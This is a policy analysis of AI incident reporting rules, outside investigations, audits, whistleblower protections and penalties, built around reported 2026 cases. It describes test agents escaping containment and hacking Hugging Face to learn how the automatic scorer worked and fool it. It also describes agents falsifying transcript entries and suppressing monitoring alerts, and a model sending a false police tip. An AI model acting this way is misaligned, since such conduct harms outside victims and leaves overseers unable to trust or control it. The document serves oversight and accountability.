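Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed. The criticism seems fair about enforcement, because a victim has no right to a notice that the developer sends voluntarily. NIST plans more work, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

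### The White House accord and its task force

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

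President Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early October, after Anthropic revealed the visa applications and other unintended actions, the task force told developers to report such incidents immediately and to deal promptly with any damage their models had caused. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government at its first formal meeting. Hoefer explains that the task force's remit is wider than the guidance on control incidents because it also covers people attacking a model or tricking it into misbehaving.

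A standard that requires developers to report incidents "immediately" needs to define when the reporting period starts. In July, a model under test at Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic may have acted fairly quickly once it knew, but the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. If the reporting period started at detection, this would count as a minor delay at most, so a better rule would keep the reporting deadline and also require developers to review agents' activity within a set time.

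No binding rule yet supports the demand for immediate disclosure. The task force met again on 12 November and discussed standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes only possible approaches, with no new rule or legal protection. The task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so its report should be due in early 2027.

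### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI addressed its brief of 18 September to policymakers, who could make its proposals compulsory. Each recommendation responds to a gap in the current rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The state laws mostly require harm first, so OpenAI had no clear duty to report the server takeover, six days before its agents reached Hugging Face.
2. Cover models in training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during training or tests, and lawyers can't agree whether the EU AI Act applies to an agent that escapes from a test.
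3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU doesn't require them. OpenAI allowed one after the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI considers that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced the attack and went to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible.
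5. Specify which data developers must preserve. California's five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of published documents, not records of what agents did.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which would encourage early and candid reports by limiting how others can use them against the developer.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. EU law doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely.

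Tracing agents is probably the hardest of these technically. A developer could make its agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, but an agent that is already ignoring its instructions may stop doing so, and a human attacker could fake the identification. Comparing the victim's records with the developer's, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, is more reliable. That only works if both still have their records, so recommendation 4 depends on recommendation 5.

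Keeping records also has drawbacks. OpenAI had about 50 petabytes to search, and logs of ordinary use contain customers' private information. A sensible rule might require developers to keep records of tests and internal deployment for a long time, since these involve few customer conversations, and all other records for a shorter period. Without a minimum retention period, a developer could delete the records of a June test before anyone thought to look at them in August.

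None of the seven recommendations creates a separate duty to notify the organisation whose systems a model entered. The federal guidance includes this notification, and the Australian cases suggest that it should come first.

| | OpenAI's framework | Federal guidance | GovAI's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, since 16 September | Voluntary, since 16 October | Recommendations to policymakers, 18 September |
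| Events covered | Misalignment, even of uncertain significance | Control incidents and near misses, but not actions an attacker directed | Legally reportable incidents plus near misses, including in training, tests and internal use |
| Who decides what counts | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, with appeal to its leaders | The developer, using its own severity scores | The law |
| Who learns of it | The public | Affected parties, the government and the public | Regulators, with lessons for other developers |
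| Follow-up | Longer investigation of complex cases | Root-cause analysis, after-action report, and a containment check before work resumes | Independent investigation of serious cases, repair plan, and checks that the developer carried it out |

A strong standard could take its definitions and technical steps from the federal guidance and its legal force from GovAI. OpenAI mainly contributes a timetable for publication, which neither a regulator nor a victim can currently enforce.

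### Candour and liability

A candid incident report can create legal risk for the company that writes it. As Hoefer points out, such a report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need these facts to prevent similar incidents, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use them to establish what the company knew and when.

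Developers have some reason not to worry about liability yet, because the main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack. But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether that law, the Federal Trade Commission's powers or a new statute could make developers liable. A company's lawyers will consider the law that might apply when a case comes to court, as well as the law in force when engineers write the report.

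Each report also makes the next incident harder to excuse, because a developer that has already reported three cases of an agent escaping from a test can't plausibly say that nobody expected a fourth. A lawyer who wanted to protect the company might therefore advise staff to write less down, or to describe an escape as a configuration error.

### How a safe harbour could work

American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by letting pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and alerts the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, to urgent hazards. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, even if the regulator learns of the violation another way.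 The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Two features would transfer well to AI. The body that collects reports is separate from the one that imposes penalties, and the protection covers close calls rather than disasters. A safe harbour for near misses would therefore most encourage developers to report the events that regulators currently learn least about.

Other features wouldn't transfer. NASA protects individual workers, who could lose their licences over one honest mistake, whereas AI reports would usually come from very large companies. NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous among thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of the model would often be enough to identify the company. A body receiving AI reports would also need to be independent. Staff at NIST's AI centre, which might otherwise be the natural choice, have been reporting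 informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A developer might hesitate to send candid reports to an office so close to politicians, and the public might doubt that the office would act on them.

The server takeover of 5 July illustrates the limits a safe harbour would need. If OpenAI had reported the takeover within three days to a body like NASA, a narrow safe harbour would have prevented regulators from fining the company on the basis of the report. It wouldn't have covered the agents' later break-in at Hugging Face, which would have counted as a new event with a victim. Hugging Face couldn't have used the July report as evidence in court, but it could still have demanded the original logs, staff messages and records of the decision to resume testing. These limits would let a company report honestly to the safety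 body while leaving the victim a way to prove negligence.

The objection to any such rule is that it shields negligence. This has some force, because Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the 2026 incidents. Chen conceded that OpenAI had things to improve internally, and also that its models had advanced faster than expected. A developer has less reason to take basic precautions if it knows that a prompt report will spare it a penalty. Companies might also file long reports purely to bring awkward facts under the protection.

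A narrow safe harbour would address most of these problems. It would protect the report but not the underlying facts, which defeats the second tactic. To limit the first, the developer could lose protection if it hid anything important, acted recklessly, failed to make the repairs it promised, or reported the same failure again without having tried to fix it. Victims' claims for compensation should stay outside the safe harbour. Some negligence would still go unpunished in exchange for being reported. That exchange makes sense for near misses that a regulator would otherwise never discover, but not for a break-in that the victim has already found.

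The task force seems to intend something much broader. According to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report citing an anonymous official, the task force advised federal agencies on 12 November to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report major security incidents. The official said older standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the task force had warned of unspecified consequences for developers that failed to report.

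A 12-month limit could serve as the kind of pilot GovAI recommends if agencies attach conditions to it and count the reports they receive before and after. The objection about negligence would be right if the limit applied to every incident a company reported, however serious or careless. Even if agencies held back, private lawsuits and action by the states could normally still go ahead, so cautious lawyers might still advise companies not to report.

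A federal law that protects companies from liability for certain monitoring and information sharing may lapse just as these discussions start. EconoTimes reports that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Act covers information about cyber threats and defences, so it would fit a report of a software flaw better than an account of why a model deceived its developer.

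### Too many reports

Near misses are much more common than incidents, so requiring developers to report them raises the risk of swamping the regulator. But near misses are most informative in large numbers. Hoefer argues that an accident shows what failed once, while near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly. One agent reaching the internet without permission may be a fluke. If a developer sees this eight times in one quarter and 40 times in the next, something has probably gone wrong with its controls.

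The solution is to ask for more detail about some incidents than others. A developer could send a short report within days whenever an agent affects an outsider or defeats a real security barrier. It could cover all other incidents in a quarterly table, with the number of each type and a sentence on any new type. The regulator could ask for the full record of any entry. OpenAI's 27 affected summaries would take up one line in the table.

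Raw counts can favor developers that monitor less, because a company that monitors all of its agents will find more problems than one that monitors a tenth of them. The table should therefore include how many tasks the agents carried out and what share of them the developer checked. Suppose one company finds 50 events after checking all of its million tasks, and another finds 10 after checking 100,000 of its million. The second company reports fewer events, but its rate is 10 per 100,000 tasks checked, compared with 5 for the first.

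Near-miss rules also need a clear limit. "Reasonably foreseeable" could cover almost any misbehaviour by a capable agent, and a cautious company might report all of it. Regulators could publish worked examples from real cases and revise them every few months. The legislature would then have to define only the general category, and developers could use the examples to judge which events to report.

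### When should the public learn what the regulator knows?

Developers should tell an affected organisation about an incident first, and the regulator within a few days, in case other organisations face the same danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also stresses getting timely, actionable information to the right people.

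Public disclosure can usually wait a little longer. If an agent has found a flaw in widely used software, publishing the details before its maker has fixed the flaw would help attackers. This justifies withholding technical details, but rarely justifies hiding that an incident happened. A government could say that a model had entered one of its websites, and that the site was offline for repairs, without explaining how the model got in.

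Any delay in telling the public needs an end date, because developers and officials both have reasons to stay quiet. A workable rule would require a short public notice once the immediate danger has passed, and no later than, say, 30 days after the developer discovered the incident. A developer or agency that wanted more time would have to persuade the regulator, which would record its reasons and publish them later. Under that rule, Australians would have heard about the Medicare breach by 11 September, about two weeks before the prime minister announced it.

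Near-miss reports need more confidentiality, because a developer has little reason to volunteer one if it expects headlines within a month. The regulator could instead publish the patterns it finds, combining several companies' reports where it can. If it knows that agents at most of the major developers have escaped from tests, it should be able to say so without naming the companies. Other organisations that test agents could then check their own controls before the same thing happens to them.

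## Can outsiders check what developers disclose?

A regulator can't rely on incident reports unless someone can check them, and developers keep most of the evidence needed to do that internal. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of its evidence. Their investigation is the most detailed public example of such a check, but OpenAI kept a good deal of control over it.

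### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR took no fee, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

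OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it even to its own researchers.

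The agreement covered seven questions and ruled out everything else:

| | Within scope | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July | Agents' unauthorised message boards during training since May; their further compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July |
| Agents' behaviour | Which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, their reasoning, any concealment, and how they worked together | Whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern; whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances |
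| Causes | Whether the hacking test itself contributed | How the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it |
| OpenAI's response | Nothing | How well its safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of its own investigation and planned fixes |

The last row shows the most serious gap. After an alert on 27 June, which falls within the agreed dates, on-call staff let the hacking test continue, but none of the seven questions allowed the team to examine why they did. OpenAI itself had asked for the question about the test, which was reasonable but also the question most likely to put some of the blame on the test's designers.

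OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but it had agreed from the start that the team could outline the scope and terms of the work. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions mentioned there. OpenAI withheld some context on how it had trained and used the research model. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version. The team changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft.

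### What the investigation added

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and that the outside report was far more revealing.

The outside team, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The usual explanation, which the technology news site The Decoder gave in July, was that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way, and the test's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its targets. The team's conclusion about motive is its most useful finding because it gives a developer a reason to remove impossible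 tasks from its own tests. A developer that believed the usual explanation might only guard its answers better.

The team also found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack took part, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The examples the team found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. If the agents thought only about their score, SB 53's deception clause is harder to apply than it would seem from the fake entries alone.

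### Was it independent?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give OpenAI credit for inviting respected researchers. But they object that OpenAI, which built the model and had strong incentives of its own, chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They also quote Cotra's view that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering to bring in investigators or share data.

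Ottenheimer (2026) is harsher in *METR DFIR Role*, a post on his security blog. He points out that the team worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled, and used free credits to run an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. In his view, policymakers received "a claim and no artifact to replay", so nobody else can repeat the analysis. He adds that METR had just disclosed a security failure in which someone used a stolen key to run up about $600,000 in charges over three weeks before anyone noticed. That failure gives developers a reason to hesitate before sharing secrets with METR, though it has no bearing on METR's independence.

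Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that many of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents. The model made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The team couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

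The METR team also admits to a conflict of interest that a contract can't easily remove. METR depends on good relations with developers, and the team knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They write that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The critics' strongest evidence is how the data available to the team changed between visits. For the first two, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of nearly 1,200 for the third visit, some of which overlapped with the first set. Greenblatt later wrote that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during that visit. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the data, but if it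 had kept to the original two days, the team would have had only a partial and probably misleading picture.

Other investigators could copy the team's test of the fuller set. The team picked 100 messages at random from the message board and checked whether its transcripts included the agents that wrote them. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The test isn't perfect, because OpenAI also supplied the messages, but a developer would find it hard to omit an important group of agents without leaving a visible gap.

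The critics are right about the terms. Three outsiders reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI decided what those conclusions could be about. The terms didn't stop the team from publishing some very unflattering facts, though, and they were better than the terms of METR's earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss-120b. For that review, METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the text it published.

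### What evaluators should state about themselves

Readers know about these weaknesses because the team described them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such statements routine. Evaluators would report and justify who they are, what they examined, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others could review the work. Staufer and colleagues analysed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted crucial context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model.

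Suppose two system cards both report that an outside laboratory found no sign of sabotage. One laboratory searched all of the developer's logs for a month, while the other spent two days reading 50 transcripts the developer had picked. The published findings are identical, but a regulator should give the first much more weight. An audit card would reveal the difference, although it wouldn't make the second laboratory more independent.

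The OpenAI investigation would do well on most of the six. It is weakest on outside review because the full transcripts remain private. A developer could reduce this problem without publishing its secrets by letting a second team it didn't choose repeat part of the analysis.

### What a comparison of companies reveals

METR had already tried a broader check. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, four companies shared non-public information, and METR documented 44 incidents. The OpenAI investigation examined one incident at one company in depth and excluded the question of whether it was part of a pattern. The *Frontier Risk Report* was better suited to that question.

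A reader of a single system card can't tell whether a failure is specific to one model or common to all of them. One developer's agents might evade a restriction because of a careless configuration, but if agents at several developers do so in similar circumstances, the cause is more likely how the whole industry trains them. METR found in May that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively when their tasks were hard. In July, OpenAI gave thousands of agents a hacking test full of impossible tasks, with the results described above. The general pattern had therefore been public for about seven weeks before the attack.

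An evaluator with private information from several companies can also notice what none of them publishes. In the earlier five-developer example, it could notice that item C was missing by asking all five developers for the figure.

The total of 44 isn't an incident rate, because companies monitor their agents to different degrees and chose whether to take part. The most secretive developers may be the ones that most need checking, and they can decline.

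After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wanted those investigations to establish which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. At OpenAI, the team could study the motives but not the training.

Placing evaluators inside a company for longer could help with this. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. With employee-level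 access in August, the team could have looked for missing transcripts itself instead of waiting for OpenAI to supply them.

### Audits required by law

All of these checks depended on the developer's consent. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, every year from 2028.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These laws could give developers qualified auditors to choose from, but a register doesn't by itself require anyone to hire one. A newer proposal, the Assure Act, would go further by placing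 outside safety auditors in major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

The case at OpenAI suggests checking whether these laws limit a developer's control over its auditor. An auditor that a developer selects, pays and can replace has the same reason for restraint that Wijk and colleagues described, and a stronger one if most of its income comes from that developer. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, or at least have to approve any dismissal. The auditor should also be able to widen the scope of the audit when it finds something unexpected. Otherwise a developer could pass by excluding awkward questions from the contract.

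An annual audit can't replace investigating an incident promptly. An auditor who arrived the spring after the Hugging Face attack would depend entirely on the records OpenAI had kept.

### Whistleblowers

Auditors also have to know what to ask for, which employees often know already. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with their directors and officers at least quarterly.

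The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed. A software engineer without those responsibilities who discovered that a system card misreported a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. An employee who revealed something alarming but legal, such as a near miss, might have no clear protection.

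The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous, encrypted reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks, which could include risks that don't involve breaking the law. But most frontier developers are American, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce a European right against a Californian employer.

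A whistleblower's report is mainly useful for giving an authority a specific question to investigate. It rarely settles the matter, since one employee may see only part of what happened. To investigate, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer, but Cal OES has no comparable power under SB 53's disclosure rules.

### Trust, but verify

Ziosi and 12 co-authors explain the reasoning behind California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Scott Singer of Carnegie was the lead writer. The paper begins with a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. To gather evidence for later laws, California's lawmakers used SB 53 to trust companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies have much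 of the expertise, and to require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies claim.

So far, California has done more to require disclosure than to verify it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in November 2025 that SB 53 offered no systematic way to verify compliance and left the state to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two audit laws of September 2026 address part of this criticism.

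Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 a critical first step. California must also get fuller reports of serious incidents, strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Fuller reports would be of limited use without stronger evaluators. If Cal OES received a report like OpenAI's on Hugging Face, it would need people who could check it against more than a thousand long transcripts. In August, even METR's team had to leave much of that work to the developer's own model.

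People with these skills are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. The Carnegie report lists several contributors who have changed jobs since working on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a writer of the report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an advisory group member, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, has joined Cal OES, which should help the office judge what developers send it. None of these moves shows that the report is biased, and listing them is the kind of openness that *Audit Cards* recommends. But if auditors and officials expect their next job to be at a developer, they have a personal reason not to offend one. Audit rules may therefore need a waiting period before an auditor can join a company it has just examined.

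## What happens to a developer that discloses too little?

Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer violates SB 53. He can do so if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, 2026). The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

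These penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins. Shortly before the governor signed it, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also described penalties of up to $1,000 a day for developers that fail to file the required disclosure statement or to correct false information.

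The European Commission can impose much larger fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information and order it to withdraw a model from the market.

### How large are the fines?

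The table converts the maximum American penalties into the time a company needs to earn that much revenue. The first row shows the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the second shows an illustrative company, and the third shows one with roughly the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent.

| Annual revenue | $1 million (one violation in California) | $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | EU maximum |
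|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days | €15 million |
| $30 billion | 17.5 minutes | 53 minutes | $900 million |
| $350 billion | 90 seconds | 4.5 minutes | $10.5 billion |

For the two larger companies, the EU maximum equals 11 days of revenue.

A developer might also compare the fine with the cost of complying. The $30 billion company takes in about $82 million a day. If finishing a risk assessment delayed a new model by one day and cost 2% of that day's revenue, the company would lose $1.6 million, more than California's maximum fine for a single violation. The fine alone therefore wouldn't justify the delay, but the damage to the company's reputation might, and so might the risk that other plaintiffs would cite the violation.

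The total also depends on how a court counts violations, because SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. A developer that omitted four assessments from each of three releases might have committed three violations or 12. Even 12 would cost the company with $30 billion in annual revenue at most three and a half hours of revenue.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the complaint and OpenAI's reply.

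OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would call for different safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category.

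OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. The company said that its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal policy, "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, and that the newer document explains how those practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

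OpenAI published its newer framework to comply with SB 53, so if the case reached a court, the company would probably struggle to argue that the promises in that framework don't count.

OpenAI might do better to argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, so it could have assigned them privately. But SB 53 also requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments made under its framework, and their results. OpenAI should therefore probably have summarised any tiers it assigned, and if it assigned none, it apparently broke its own promise.

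OpenAI's best defence is probably that its Preparedness assessments were the same work under another name. A judge might accept this for cyber offence, where Astra's rating was about as alarming as it could be. The argument is much less convincing for loss of control if the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover that risk. The missing assessment also matters most for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before Astra's release.

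The state would have a weaker case on harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it, so a transparency report may not have to cover it. The four categories match those in the EU Code, and OpenAI may have written the tiers mainly for the AI Office, which receives such results in confidence. That could explain why the tiers are missing from the public cards, but it wouldn't release OpenAI from a promise in a document it also published for California.

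Under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. If that was the purpose of the June preview, OpenAI didn't owe a transparency report for it, and there might be fewer violations.

Good faith wouldn't be a complete defence. SB 53's good-faith exception protects reasonable statements that turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow a framework. A judge could still treat an honest misunderstanding as less severe and set a lower fine.

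The Midas Project can't take these arguments to court under SB 53, and the attorney general doesn't appear to have responded publicly to its complaint. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had already said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

### Why a vague policy is safer

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that under SB 53 it's "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". His group could build its complaint against OpenAI only because the company had chosen a precise rule.

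Suppose one developer promises a risk tier in four categories for every model, and another promises to "assess severe risks as appropriate". Both then release a model without assessing loss of control. Outsiders know equally little about the two models, but only the first developer has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers would sensibly advise it to delete the tiers. Under SB 53, it would only have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

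Developers also face some pressure to keep their policies precise. The EU Code requires signatories to define risk tiers, so OpenAI can't simply abandon them. A precise policy may also reassure business customers. But a developer could satisfy the Code by giving the AI Office a detailed framework and still publish a vaguer one in California.

SB 53 lists ten topics but requires developers only to describe their approach to each. Stricter requirements would help. For each category of risk, a law could require at least one threshold, the test that measures it, what the developer will do if a model crosses it, and when the developer will publish the result. A developer could still choose a lenient threshold, but everyone could see that it was lenient. New York's new office could try this under its rulemaking power.

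California would probably need new legislation. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review doesn't cover what a framework must contain or which incidents a developer must report.

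The ban on misleading statements does less to discourage vagueness. It works well against a specific lie, such as a claim that outside experts tested a model when they didn't, but a claim to have "robust safeguards" is much harder to prove false. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois's ban has a good-faith exception like California's. These exceptions are reasonable, because developers would otherwise say even less, but they leave vague reassurances mostly unpunished.

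Another remedy would be to let developers depart from their frameworks openly. A developer that skipped a promised assessment would have to say so in the system card, explain why and describe what it did instead. The state would then fine silent departures and inadequate substitutes, which would make it much less risky for developers to make precise promises. OpenAI, for example, could have added a paragraph to Astra's card explaining why it had used its Preparedness levels. Developers might abuse this by making excuses for breaking every inconvenient promise, so the attorney general would need to be able to challenge weak ones.

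### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted on the Hugging Face attack, mostly through laws much older than SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, shows that he had opened an investigation by 6 September. He probably served the subpoena on 30 September, because the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), finalised on 1 October, dates it only as "yesterday".

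On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change those practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Its introduction accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies in connection with containment and monitoring, not the missing risk tiers. Bonta had good reasons to look beyond SB 53. Cal OES had already decided that the attack wasn't a reportable incident, and SB 53's penalty section provides for a fine but not a court order to change a company's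 practices. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so the state can use the older laws alongside it.

Much of the case concerns under-disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it responded to his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

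OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report and OpenAI's new framework for reporting misalignment. His reply relies partly on comparison with other developers. Their failures may help OpenAI show that containing agents is hard, but they don't answer the charge that it withheld records from an investigator.

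Pusateri's point about candour is stronger, because Boone reports that Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure, in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that had published nothing would have been harder to sue, and safe harbours are meant to address this problem.

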